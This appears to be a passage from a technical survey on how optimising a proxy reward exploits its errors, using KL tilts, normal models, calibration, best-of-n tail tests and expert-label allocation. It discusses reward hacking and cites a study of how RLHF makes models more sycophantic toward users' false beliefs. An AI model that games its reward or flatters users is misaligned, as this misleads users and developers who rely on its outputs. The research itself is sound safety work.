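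Other ways of reweighting by score can exploit quite different amounts of error. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. If U(y) is the probability that response y passes a test, the trained policy is π0(y) U(y)/E0[U], which weights each response by its score rather than by the exponential of its score. Russo proves that the relative gain in the pass rate equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of U to its mean. By the same algebra, the exploited error is Cov0(X, U)/E0[U], so in this case it can be calculated from the covariance and the mean pass rate under the reference policy.

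On Wahi's five responses, this method raises the mean score from 0.300 to 0.659 and exploits 0.014 of error. A proxy tilt with the same mean score uses less KL (0.58 nats rather than 0.74) but exploits 0.055 of error, about four times as much. This is because the tilt's exponential weighting puts more weight on the highest scores, which here belong to the overrated responses.

### Independent true reward and error

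Since U = V + X, the weight exp(λU) is the product of exp(λV) and exp(λX), so we can apply the proxy tilt in two steps, tilting π0 in the true reward and then tilting the result in the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this split to compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward. The second step generally differs from tilting π0 in the error, because the first step may have changed how common large errors are. For example, if good responses tend to have larger errors, the first step raises the mean error.

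Independence removes this interaction. Suppose that V and X are independent over responses from π0. The first step then leaves the distribution of errors unchanged, and the second leaves the distribution of true rewards unchanged. Under π_λ, V and X are still independent, and the errors have exactly the distribution they would have under P_λ, the error tilt of the same strength. The mean error is therefore

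E_λ[X] = Λ′(λ),

where Λ is again the log moment-generating function of the error. This is the worst case for the part of the KL spent on error. The divergence of the proxy tilt splits in the same way:

KL(π_λ‖π0) = KL(tilt in V‖π0) + KL(P_λ‖π0).

The proxy tilt exploits less error than the worst case at the same KL only because it uses some of the KL to increase true reward. When the KL limit is small, the fraction used on error is Var0(X)/Var0(U), which equals ρ² if error and true reward are independent. The largest error that can be exploited grows roughly as the square root of the KL, so using a fraction ρ² of the KL on error produces about ρ times the worst-case error.

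For the four responses, the proxy tilt at λ = 1 uses 0.111 nats on true reward and 0.111 on error. An error tilt would need only 0.111 nats to reach the same mean error of 0.731. With the full 0.222 nats, it would reach the worst case of 0.820. This multiplies the exploited error by 1.39, slightly less than √2, so the proxy tilt's share of the worst-case exploited error is 0.72, slightly above ρ, which is 1/√2, or 0.71.

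Independent error lowers the true reward achieved at a given KL, but not at a given β. Under the proxy tilt, V has the same distribution as it would after training on V itself with the same β, so the mean true reward of the four responses is 0.731 in both cases. The proxy tilt uses 0.222 nats to reach that reward, while training on V would need only 0.111 nats and would reach 0.820 with the full 0.222.

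## Normally distributed reward and error

In both worked examples, the attained share changed with the KL budget. It stays constant in one standard model, where V and X are jointly normal under π0, meaning that every weighted sum of the two is normally distributed. This is an idealisation, because a language model has finitely many responses, so V and X have largest values, whereas a normal distribution has none. But it gives short formulas for the exploited error, the KL and the worst case.

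### Tilting a normal distribution

Write σ_V, σ_X and σ_U for the standard deviations under π0, and c for Cov(V, X). Since U = V + X,

σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c,  Cov(X, U) = σ_X² + c,  Cov(V, U) = σ_V² + c.

A normal variable Z with mean m and variance s² satisfies log E[exp(Z)] = m + s²/2. To find how errors are distributed under the proxy tilt, apply this to λU + tX and to λU, and subtract:

log E_λ[exp(tX)] = log E0[exp(λU + tX)] − log E0[exp(λU)] = t(E0[X] + λ(σ_X² + c)) + t²σ_X²/2.

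The right side is the log moment-generating function of a normal variable with mean E0[X] + λ(σ_X² + c) and variance σ_X², so the tilt changes the mean of the error but not its variance. The same steps work for any weighted sum of V and X, so the tilt shifts the joint distribution without changing any variance or covariance.

The mean score moves by λσ_U². For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, a special case of the general formula that *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) takes from a textbook. Here that gives

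D = (λσ_U²)²/(2σ_U²) = λ²σ_U²/2.

So a budget of D nats allows λ = √(2D)/σ_U, and

exploited error = λ(σ_X² + c) = √(2D) (σ_X² + c)/σ_U = ρσ_X√(2D).

For the error tilt, X replaces U throughout, and the worst case is σ_X√(2D). Aouad and colleagues assume that true reward is normal and derive the matching limit on its gains from the same Donsker–Varadhan inequality.

The attained share is therefore ρ at every budget. For other distributions, ρ is generally only the small-budget limit, because Cov_λ(X, U) can change as the tilt strengthens, whereas here it stays constant. The small-budget formula for the distance between the two tilts is also exact here, so the proxy tilt is 2(1 − ρ)D nats from the worst case for any D.

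When X and U are jointly normal, the average error at each score is linear in the score. If the slope is positive, the proxy tilt exploits as much error as any policy that reweights by score alone.

### What raises and lowers ρ

In terms of the variances and the covariance,

ρ = (σ_X² + c)/(σ_U σ_X).

If V and X are independent, c is zero and ρ = σ_X/σ_U. The proxy tilt then uses a fraction ρ² of its KL on error, whatever the KL limit.

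To see the effect of dependence, let r be the correlation of V with X and let s = σ_X/σ_V be the relative size of the error. Dividing through by σ_V gives

ρ = (s + r)/√(1 + s² + 2rs).

For a fixed r strictly between −1 and 1, ρ rises with s, from near r when errors are much smaller than the true reward to near 1 when they are much larger. When the error has a tenth of the spread of the true reward, ρ is 0.10 if the two are independent and 0.57 if r is 0.5. In the second case, optimisation exploits more than half of the worst case, although the worst case is itself small.

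Raising r raises ρ, provided the proxy correlates positively with the true reward. ρ is negative only if c is below −σ_X², which is possible only when the error varies less than the true reward. When the error varies more, ρ cannot fall below √(1 − σ_V²/σ_X²). If the error's standard deviation is twice the true reward's, ρ is at least about 0.87, whatever the correlation between V and X.

These rules can be pictured by drawing V and X as arrows whose lengths are their standard deviations, with an angle between them whose cosine is r. U is the sum of the two arrows and lies between them. The cosine of its angle with X is ρ, and the cosine of its angle with V is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Lengthening X turns U towards X. The two angles add up to the angle between V and X, so a proxy that points in nearly the same direction as its error may point in nearly the same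 direction as the true reward or directly away from it, depending on r.

### Five settings at 2 nats

Let σ_V = 1 and D = 2 nats, so √(2D) = 2. No policy within this KL limit can raise or lower the mean true reward by more than 2.

| Setting | ρ | Exploited error | Largest possible | Rise in score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_X = 0.5, independent | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 2.24 | 1.79 |
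| σ_X = 0.5, Cov(V, X) = −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| X = V/2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| X = −V/2 | −1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| X = −2V | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

In the first setting, the tilt uses 1.6 nats of KL divergence to increase true reward and 0.4 to increase error. The gain in true reward is still 89% of the maximum.

The second setting has errors of the same size, but they are negatively correlated with the true reward, just enough to make ρ zero. This change in covariance removes the exploited error, so the whole rise in proxy score is a rise in true reward. But the true gain is slightly smaller than in the first setting, because the proxy's correlation with the true reward is lower (0.87 instead of 0.89).

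When X = V/2 or X = −2V, true reward is a linear function of the error, and the proxy tilt is the same as the error tilt. This tilt produces the largest possible gain in true reward when X = V/2 and the largest possible loss when X = −2V, where the proxy is −V. The attained share is 1 in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell them apart. The developer can instead use the correlation between the proxy and true reward, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

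At 2 nats, X = −V/2 and X = V/2 give the same policy, because both proxies are increasing linear functions of V. The exploited error is −1.0 for X = −V/2 and 1.0 for X = V/2, and this difference comes entirely from the units of the proxy. Multiplying the proxy scores by 2 in the first case, or by 2/3 in the second, would remove the error. No positive multiplier can remove it when X = −2V, because that proxy decreases as V increases.

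### True reward never turns

In this model, the change in true reward is (σ_V² + c)/σ_U² times the rise in score. This ratio does not depend on the budget, so as the budget grows, true reward either keeps rising, keeps falling or stays constant.

Gao and colleagues derived the ratio for independent noise and noticed that it didn't fit their measurements, in which true reward rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise in their reward models violated the derivation's assumptions or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

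*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) obtains the same ratio with dependent errors and a different kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses that score above a rising threshold. The paper assumes that the true reward varies more than the error, which is sufficient but not necessary for σ_V² + c to be positive. For example, an independent error with σ_X = 2 would still leave a true gain of 0.89 at 2 nats.

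Under the threshold rule, the correlation between the score and the true reward falls to zero even as the true reward keeps rising. This happens because the scores of the selected responses lie in a narrow band just above the threshold, while responses with equal scores still differ in true reward as much as before. An exponential tilt does not cut off the distribution, so the correlation does not change. A falling correlation among selected responses therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has stopped helping.

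### How normal real scores are

The evidence is better for a roughly normal distribution than for an exactly normal one. Aouad and colleagues checked their assumption on four prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, scored by the large reward model that served as their true reward. All four distributions were skewed left, with a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Their skewness ranged from −0.75 to −0.22, compared with zero for a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues also found an approximately normal shape with a left skew for one open reward model. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, treat the scores for each prompt as normal to decide when to stop sampling, but they expect low outliers, so their method replaces any score in the lowest 1% of the expected range with the running mean.

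Optimisation depends mostly on the upper tail, where a normal distribution may fit better. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) scored 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. Most of the scores were distributed irregularly, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Their method assumes a normal distribution only for scores above a threshold.

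Other results fit the assumption of normality less well. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes rewards that form two overlapping bell curves for each prompt instead of one, under three reward models, and suggests that training on comparisons pushes the rewards of preferred and rejected responses apart. A tilt then shifts each cluster and also moves probability from the lower one to the upper one, so the covariances change as the tilt increases. *RewardBench* (2024), which compares many reward models on a fixed dataset, notes that their scores should ideally be close to normal but usually are not.

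Skew has a predictable first effect. Keeping one more term in the log moment-generating function changes the worst case to about

σ_X(√(2D) + γD/3),

where γ is the skewness of the error. The same formula holds for the largest rise in score, with the score's own standard deviation and skewness. At half a nat, a skewness of −0.75 lowers that rise by about an eighth. Errors could well lean the other way, since a few badly overrated responses give X a long right tail, and then the normal formula understates the worst case. In Wahi's five-response example, it gives 0.29 at 2.66 nats, while the true worst case is 0.613. The formula remains a valid upper limit for some distributions that are not normal. Mroueh proves it for any reward whose log moment-generating function, after subtracting the mean, is nowhere above that of a normal variable with variance σ².

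The normal formula can overestimate the possible gain when scores are bounded. Suppose the score is 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, and π0 passes half the time. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the formula predicts that the average score will rise by 1.0 at 2 nats. It can rise by only 0.5, and always passing takes 0.69 nats. Tests and graded marks have this kind of ceiling, but Mroueh points out that most reward models don't, because their last step is an unrestricted linear layer.

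The tilt raises the mean score by √(2D) standard deviations, so the larger the KL budget D, the further into the tail normality must hold. At 8 nats, the average response scores 4 standard deviations above the old mean. Responses from π0 exceed that score about once in 32,000, so a sample of 8,192 would usually contain none.

All these measurements concern scores, or use a reward model in place of the true reward, so none of them measures the error directly. Normal scores do not imply normal errors. Suppose scores are exactly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is right about every response that scores below 3, but every response above 3, about one in 740, scores that high only because of a flaw in the proxy and has a true reward of zero. Under π0, ρ is 0.12, and the joint normal formula predicts an exploited error of 0.03 at 2 nats, but the actual error is 0.55. Mean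 true reward rises to 1.45 at about 2.2 nats and then falls to 0.39 at 8 nats, although the distribution of scores stays bell-shaped throughout.

Rare responses can even reverse the effect of optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimising a reward changes how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement on a given prompt increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can make agreement increase even if correcting responses have the higher average. This could not happen under joint normality, because a covariance that starts negative stays negative at every KL limit.

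## A proxy that is right on average at every score

One setting in the normal model had an exploited error of zero, even though its errors had half the spread of the true reward. The proxy in that setting was calibrated, meaning that the responses with any given score have that score as their average true reward:

E0[V | U = u] = u for every score u.

A calibrated proxy can be badly wrong about individual responses, as long as its errors average to zero at each score. Calibration removes the exploited error without any assumption of normality.

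### No exploited error at any strength

As shown earlier, a policy that reweights by score alone can exploit only the average error at each score. For a calibrated proxy, that average is u − E0[V | U = u] = 0 at every score, so such a policy exploits no error. This holds for the proxy tilt at every λ, however large the variance of X.

The change-of-measure bound depends on how widely errors vary, so it can be far too high. Suppose that U and X are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 3. The proxy is calibrated, but its correlation with the true reward is only 0.32. At 2 nats, the error tilt would raise the mean error by 6 and lower the true reward by the same amount. The proxy tilt raises both the score and the true reward by 2, with no exploited error.

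The large errors still reduce the gain in true reward, which would have been 6.3 with a tilt in V itself. But no other policy that reweights by score alone could do better than the proxy tilt at the same KL, because the mean true reward of every such policy equals its mean score, which the proxy tilt maximises.

The result holds only if the policy leaves the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores unchanged. Training that changes them, perhaps by accident, can exploit error even in a calibrated proxy.

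Calibration must also hold within each prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two equally likely responses. Both responses to the easy prompt have a true reward of 2, and they score 1 and 2. Both responses to the hard prompt have a true reward of 0, and they score 0 and 1. Pooled over the prompts, the proxy is calibrated, because responses that score 1 have an average true reward of 1. But optimisation only shifts probability between responses to the same prompt, which here are equally good, so the entire rise in score is exploited error.

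### True reward plus independent noise

Now suppose that the proxy is the true reward plus an error independent of it. A response can score highly because it is good or because its error is large, so high scores overstate the true reward on average. Manheim and Garrabrant called this regressional Goodhart in a 2018 classification of the ways in which a measure fails once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues put it into a formula, which in the present notation is

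E0[V | U = u] = E0[V] + (u − E0[U]) × σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) + ε.

The assumptions are that V and X are independent and have densities, and that V is normal. If X is normal too, ε is zero. If X instead always lies within δ of its mean, ε shrinks faster than σ_X² as δ goes to zero.

The proof for small errors shows why the proxy overstates true reward. Above the mean, the density of true reward falls, so slightly more responses have a true reward just below a given score u than just above it. A response that scores u is therefore more likely to be overrated than underrated.

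*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects it. The correction replaces each score with the average true reward at that score. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation is half that of the true reward, the correction multiplies the score's distance from its mean by 0.8. At a KL limit of 2 nats, this reduces the exploited error from 0.45 to 0, but the worst case falls only from 1.0 to 0.89.

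However, the correction does not improve the policy at 2 nats. Multiplying every score by 0.8 is equivalent to lowering λ by a fifth, so the corrected proxy leads to the same policies, and the true reward at 2 nats still rises by 1.79. The correction does improve the forecast, because the score now also rises by 1.79 instead of 2.24. In this case the exploited error measured how much the original score overstated the gain in true reward. Recalibration changes which policies are available only when the average true reward does not rise linearly with the score.

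### When training gives a calibrated score

Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict ratings of responses drawn from π0, by minimising the mean squared error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the resulting score is calibrated. If it were not, replacing each score U with E0[V | U] would reduce the mean squared error by

E0[(U − E0[V | U])²],

so the original score could not have been the best fit. The argument needs only that the model can also represent this corrected score. It does not need the model to notice everything that matters about a response. A reward model that never checks whether a cited source exists can still be calibrated, because good and bad citations then average out at each score.

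A limited model class weakens the guarantee. Linear regression with an intercept makes the error uncorrelated with the score under the reference policy, so ρ is zero, but the average error may still vary nonlinearly with the score. For example, let the score U be standard normal under the reference policy, and let the average true reward at score u be u − 0.1(u² − 1). The best straight-line predictor is u itself. A proxy tilt that moves the mean score to λ exploits 0.1λ² of error, or 0.2 per nat of KL. The average true reward rises until λ = 5 and then falls.

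With finite data, a fitted score picks up noise from its labels. If a developer scores each kind of answer by averaging four ratings, and the noise in one rating has the same standard deviation as the true reward, each average is the true reward plus noise with half that standard deviation. This is the independent-noise case above, and multiplying each average's distance from the overall mean by 0.8 would restore calibration. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and that more data generally led to higher true reward after optimisation.

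Pairwise comparisons raise a further problem, because the usual loss does not train the proxy to predict the average true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels always favoured the response with the higher true reward, however small the difference, so they carried no information about the size of the difference. The researchers corrected for this afterwards by rescaling each proxy, but a single scale factor cannot correct a nonlinear relationship between the proxy score and the average true reward.

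Even labels with realistic randomness need not give calibration. Sargood and colleagues prove that the score learned from unlimited rankings can differ from the average true reward when the model sees only part of what matters. A small calculation shows how. Suppose a reward model can distinguish three equally common kinds of answer:

| Kind | True reward | Average true reward | Score fitted to comparisons |
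|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 or 4, equally often | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| C | Always 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.44 |

Labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their true rewards. C beats A in 86% of comparisons. B beats A in 74%, because half of the B answers are no better than A. A wide win counts no more than a narrow one, so the fitted scores rank C above B even though B has the higher average true reward.

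### The average true reward as a target

When Sargood and colleagues combine cheap rewards into one score, their ideal is the tilt in the true reward, and they look for the score-only tilt with the smallest KL from it. The exact answer is a tilt in

(1/λ) log E0[exp(λV) | U].

For small λ this is approximately the average true reward at each score plus λ/2 times the variance of true reward at that score. Using the average alone increases the KL by only about

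(λ⁴/8) × Var0(Var0(V | U)),

while the unavoidable part of the KL shrinks as λ². This supports training the score by regression, but the result is a limit as λ goes to zero, and it assumes bounded rewards.

At larger strengths the exact answer can be quite different. For the three kinds of answer at λ = 1, it gives B a value of 3.33 instead of 2, because the ideal policy would choose the good B answers and avoid the bad ones. A score-only policy cannot separate them, so it imitates the ideal policy best by producing more of both. The policy that imitates best reaches a mean true reward of 1.91 with 0.51 nats of KL, while a tilt in the average true reward reaches 1.95 with the same KL. The average true reward is therefore only an approximate target for imitating the ideal policy but, by the earlier argument, an exact one for raising true reward with a score-only policy.

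In their experiments, Sargood and colleagues used a fixed strength of 1, which is outside the range the theory covers. One experiment combined four automatic image scores to predict a more expensive one, with a separate fit for each of seven prompts. With 32 rated images per prompt, which was too few to estimate the right target well, the fitted combination's KL from the ideal tilt averaged 0.466, worse than the 0.436 from weighting the four scores equally. With 256 rated images, it fell to 0.415.

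### Scores that the reference policy rarely reaches

The average true reward is hardest to estimate at scores that π0 rarely produces. Suppose the proxy score U is standard normal under π0, and the average true reward at score u is u for scores up to 3 and 6 − u above that. The proxy is then perfectly calibrated for all but 0.13% of reference responses. A tilt of strength λ makes the scores normal with mean λ and standard deviation 1, and gives a KL divergence of λ²/2 nats from π0.

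| λ | KL (nats) | Mean score | Mean true reward | Responses scoring above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.83 | 16% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.20 | 50% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4 | 1.83 | 84% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 0.98 | 98% |

True reward changes with λ at a rate equal to the share of responses below 3 minus the share above 3. It therefore peaks at λ = 3, where the two shares are equal. At λ = 6, where the KL divergence is 18 nats, it has fallen back to its value at λ = 0.

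A developer would have trouble seeing this in advance. A sample of 1,000 reference responses contains 1.35 responses above 3 on average, and about a quarter of such samples contain none. The few that do turn up would not look alarming either. Their average true reward is 2.72, far above the overall mean, and the proxy overrates them by only 0.57 on average. The damage comes from scores of 4 and 5, which the reference policy almost never reaches. (If the proxy grossly overrates a few rare responses, the decline can start at a much smaller KL.)

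Gao and colleagues thought that failures of this kind, known as extremal Goodhart, were the main cause of the fall in true reward that they measured. Their example is a reward model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* makes the related point that the breakdown may not be visible under weak optimisation.

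The remedy is to rate responses from the optimised policy. Reweighting by score leaves the average true reward at each score unchanged, so the new ratings measure the same curve as before, but at the scores the policy now reaches. At λ = 3, half of the policy's responses score above 3, and a hundred ratings would show the turn in the curve clearly unless true reward varied widely among responses with the same score. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model in this way. They assumed that their fitted curves would keep the same coefficients in every round and that distances, measured as the square root of KL, would add across rounds. For a fixed total distance, k rounds would then raise the final true reward by an amount proportional to log k, but would not reduce the part of the shortfall due to independent noise.

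### Tail calibration in best-of-n selection

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, test the top of the score range in real reward models. They study best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. This also reweights by score alone, so it would exploit no error in a calibrated proxy. They convert scores to ranks within each prompt and write Q(q) for the average true reward at quantile q. The expected true reward of the selected response is then

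∫ Q(q) n qⁿ⁻¹ dq, for q from 0 to 1,

an identity they credit to Khalaf and colleagues. At n = 64, about half the weight falls in the top 1% of scores. They prove that true reward, as a function of n, cannot change direction more often than Q does. They also prove that a change in Q confined to the top fraction δ of scores has an effect of at most nδ times the range of true reward, so a small n cannot reveal it. In the example above, Q turns down in the top 0.13%, and true reward would keep rising until n was between 500 and 600.

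Their test statistic, the tail excess, is the average true reward of the highest-scoring responses minus the average over all responses. They applied it to a public dataset with 32 responses to each prompt, from four language models released in 2024. The true reward was whether the response was correct, and the tail was the top four responses out of 32. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, which gave 65 combinations.

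The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2, and by n = 32 the share of correct answers had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. Selecting with three other models was already harmful at n = 2, and selecting from 32 responses lowered correctness by 7.6 to 17.1 points compared with a random choice.

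Gui and colleagues checked whether the statistic could guide the choice of n. They split the prompts in half. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the best n for that half and tested it on the other. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. A softer selection rule that used every response did about as well.

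The tail excess also predicted well where a limit on n would help. It ranked a case where the limit clearly helped above one where it did not 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which uses the whole range of scores, did so 97.2% of the time, and the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. The limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 cases, so the comparison is not very informative.

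A positive tail excess is much weaker than calibration, because it requires only that top-scoring responses be better than average, not that they be as good as their scores. The proxy whose true reward falls at scores above 3 would easily pass the test with 32 responses per prompt, and would pass even if the tail included only scores above 3. Gui and colleagues prove that their own method has a similar limit, because no set of responses, however large, can rule out a decline at some larger n.

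## Rare responses that the proxy overrates

A proxy can also be right about nearly every response and badly wrong about a few. Its errors then barely affect statistics computed under the reference policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues study the simplest version of this problem and propose a way to choose which responses experts should rate before training begins.

### One good response and many bad ones

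In their model, a prompt has one good response, whose true reward and score are both 0, and K bad responses, each with a true reward of −1 and a score of γ > 0. The reference policy π0 gives the bad responses a total probability of ε, split equally among them. The error is therefore 0 for the good response and 1 + γ for each bad one.

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, this proxy looks excellent. Its mean squared error under π0 is 0.004, and a sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no bad response.

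But error and score each take only two values, and the higher error always comes with the higher score. So ρ = 1, and the proxy tilt is an error tilt at every strength. It gives the bad responses a total probability of

ε exp(λγ) / (1 − ε + ε exp(λγ)).

This is 2% at λ = 3, 13% at λ = 5 and 96% at λ = 10. At λ = 10 the tilt has used 6.43 nats of KL, and the mean true reward has fallen from −0.001 to −0.957. No policy within the same KL budget could exploit more error. With γ = 1 the true reward is exactly −U, so the proxy ranks every bad response above every good one, although comparisons between the two are very rare under π0.

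### A flaw hidden by ordinary variation

Real responses also differ in quality, and because of this variation the flaw may barely affect the correlation. Suppose that V is standard normal under π0, and that the proxy is exact except that it overrates one response in a million by 10, independently of V. The error then has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so ρ is 0.01.

A developer who relied on ρ would expect training to exploit about 1% of the worst case. That holds for weak optimisation only.

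| λ | KL (nats) | Flawed responses under the proxy tilt | Flawed responses under the error tilt with the same KL | Attained share | Correlation of X with U under the proxy tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 14% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 1.38 | 7.1 | 50% | 56% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 99.8% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.41 |

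(In the last row the budget exceeds the 13.8 nats that an error tilt can use, so the comparison is with a policy that gives only flawed responses.)

The switch follows from the covariance under the current tilt, which is the rate at which exploited error grows with λ. If p is the current probability of a flawed response, the covariance of X with U is 100p(1 − p). Under π0 this is 0.0001. It reaches its maximum of 25 when half the responses are flawed, which happens at

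λ = log(1/ε)/10 = 1.38.

The correlation of X with U rises along with the covariance but later falls back to 0.41. By then nearly every response has the flaw, so the error hardly varies and most of the remaining variation in score comes from true reward. The attained share stays near 1 because it measures all the error exploited so far.

The switch depends on the logarithm of ε, so a flaw's rarity does little to prevent it. A flaw of the same size that appeared once in a billion responses would cause the switch at λ = 2.07.

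The switch is also abrupt. Between λ = 1.16 and λ = 1.60, flawed responses go from 10% to 90% of the total, and the KL from 1.7 to 13.4 nats. Without the flaw, the KL would have gone only from 0.7 to 1.3. A developer who fixes the penalty weight β could therefore pass through the whole switch by lowering β from 0.86 to 0.62. A hard limit on KL works better here. Any policy that gives flawed responses a probability p has a KL of at least p log(1/ε) − log 2, so with D nats

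p ≤ (D + log 2)/log(1/ε).

At 2 nats this allows at most 19% of responses to be flawed. The exact maximum is 18%, and the proxy tilt reaches 12%.

### When the flawed responses are also bad

So far the exploited error has not reduced the true reward. The flaw is independent of V, so the mean true reward equals λ and keeps rising even as the policy produces more overrated responses. The flaw does waste KL, since using the same 15.8 nats to optimise V alone would have raised true reward by 5.6 instead of 2.

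Now suppose that a flawed response is worth 5 less than an ordinary one on average but still scores 10 higher, so its average error is 15. The scores are distributed as before, so the proxy tilt gives flawed responses the same probability p at each λ, and the table and ρ do not change. But the mean true reward is now λ − 5p. It rises to 0.89 near λ = 1, falls through zero near 1.27 and reaches its lowest value, −3.1, near 1.77. After that it rises slowly, because the tilt starts to favour the better responses among the flawed ones.

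True reward begins to fall at about 0.7 nats, when the attained share is only about 0.3, so a modest share does not mean that further optimisation is safe.

Shapira and colleagues give an example in which rare high scores have the opposite effect. Every response that agrees with a user's false belief gets a reward of 1. Responses that correct the user get 0, except for a small fraction η that get R. If ηR is below 1, agreement has the higher average reward, so weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. Under strong optimisation, the few highly rewarded corrections outweigh this difference, and agreement falls below its original rate. With η = 0.001 and R = 3, this happens once λ exceeds about 3.4. At any strength λ, optimisation favours whichever group has the larger average of exp(λU).

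### Why labels on reference responses miss the flaw

The usual way to check a proxy is to have experts rate some responses from π0. In the one-in-a-million example, a sample of 10,000 responses from π0 would have only a 1% chance of including a flawed one, while a sample of 100 from the proxy tilt at λ = 1 would have an 89% chance.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) met the same difficulty in *PoEM*, where they predict the policy that training on a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards. To judge in advance whether a combination will work, they measure how well it fits the new reward on a calibration sample. The KL between the predicted policy and the true optimum is the log of the average exponentiated misfit, minus the mean misfit. For small misfits, this is close to half the misfit's variance. They warn that a rare exploit missing from the sample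 can dominate the exponential average without changing the fit score. For rewards outside their training set, they therefore draw the sample from the trained policies.

For the one-in-a-million flaw at λ = 2, the KL divergence of the true-reward tilt from the proxy-reward tilt is 6.19 nats, but the variance formula gives 0.0002.

One remedy is to improve the proxy where scores are high. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors there matter most for training, and that the main obstacle is producing enough high-reward examples to learn from. It uses rubrics, written lists of grading criteria, to describe what makes a very good response. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead study how to allocate a fixed number of expert labels.

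### Regret and the envelope distribution

In their procedure, a developer draws n responses from some query distribution q, obtains their true rewards, and uses these labels to turn the judge's score U into a corrected score R. Training then optimises R. Write π_R and π_V for the tilts of strength λ in R and in V. The regret is the amount by which π_R falls short of π_V on the KL-regularised objective with V as the reward. It equals β KL(π_R‖π_V), and they prove that

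regret ≤ (λ/2) × C × Var_q(V − R).

The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a tilt to its probability under q. This maximum covers every response and the tilt in every reward on the straight line between R and V.

The proof uses the integral formula for the KL between two tilts. At each point on the path between the tilts, the variance of V − R is at most C times its variance under q, and the formula's weights integrate to one half.

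In the two-valued example with ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and λ = 10, suppose the developer labels responses from π0 and happens to correct nothing. The variance of V − R under π0 is only 0.004, but the tilt makes bad responses 957 times as common, so the bound is 19.1. That is about twelve times the actual regret of 1.60, but the bound still reveals a real problem: the labels come from a distribution that hardly covers the responses training will favour.

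A developer cannot compute C without knowing V. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose a class of rewards that they assume contains both V and R, and look for the q with the smallest worst-case ratio over the class. The solution is the envelope distribution, which goes back to Shtarkov's work on data compression. It is built by taking the highest probability that any tilt in the class gives each response, then rescaling these probabilities so that they sum to one.

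Their class contains every reward that differs from U by a function with a standard deviation of at most M under the judge-optimised policy and a range of at most S. For a response with probability s under that policy, the envelope's weight before rescaling is

s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−λσ)), where σ is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S.

This is the probability the response would have if its own score rose by σ and every other score stayed the same. The envelope therefore favours rarer responses than the judge-optimised policy does. To sample from it, a developer trains a policy on the uncorrected judge, draws responses from that policy, and accepts the rarer ones more often. The cap S keeps this practical, because without it the envelope would be almost uniform over an enormous number of rare texts. Even with the cap, one small simulation would have needed about 240,000 draws for each accepted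 response. Fine-tuning with a bonus for rare responses gives the same distribution, but this has been tested only where every response could be listed.

### How many labels are needed

For the model with K bad responses, Dandapanthula and colleagues compare query distributions under a simple correction rule. A label corrects only the score of the labelled response, so each bad response needs its own label. Sampling from π0 requires on the order of (K/ε) log K labels, whereas sampling from the envelope requires about K log K. No other distribution can improve on that order with independent draws.

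When K = 100, ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and λ = 10, there is at least a 95% chance that a dozen or so bad responses remain unlabelled after 71,000 labels from π0. These are enough to make the trained policy give a bad response at least 72% of the time. With the envelope, and with M and S large enough for the theorem to apply, 1,536 labels are enough to find every bad response with at least 95% probability. The trained policy then gives a bad response about once in 22 million responses.

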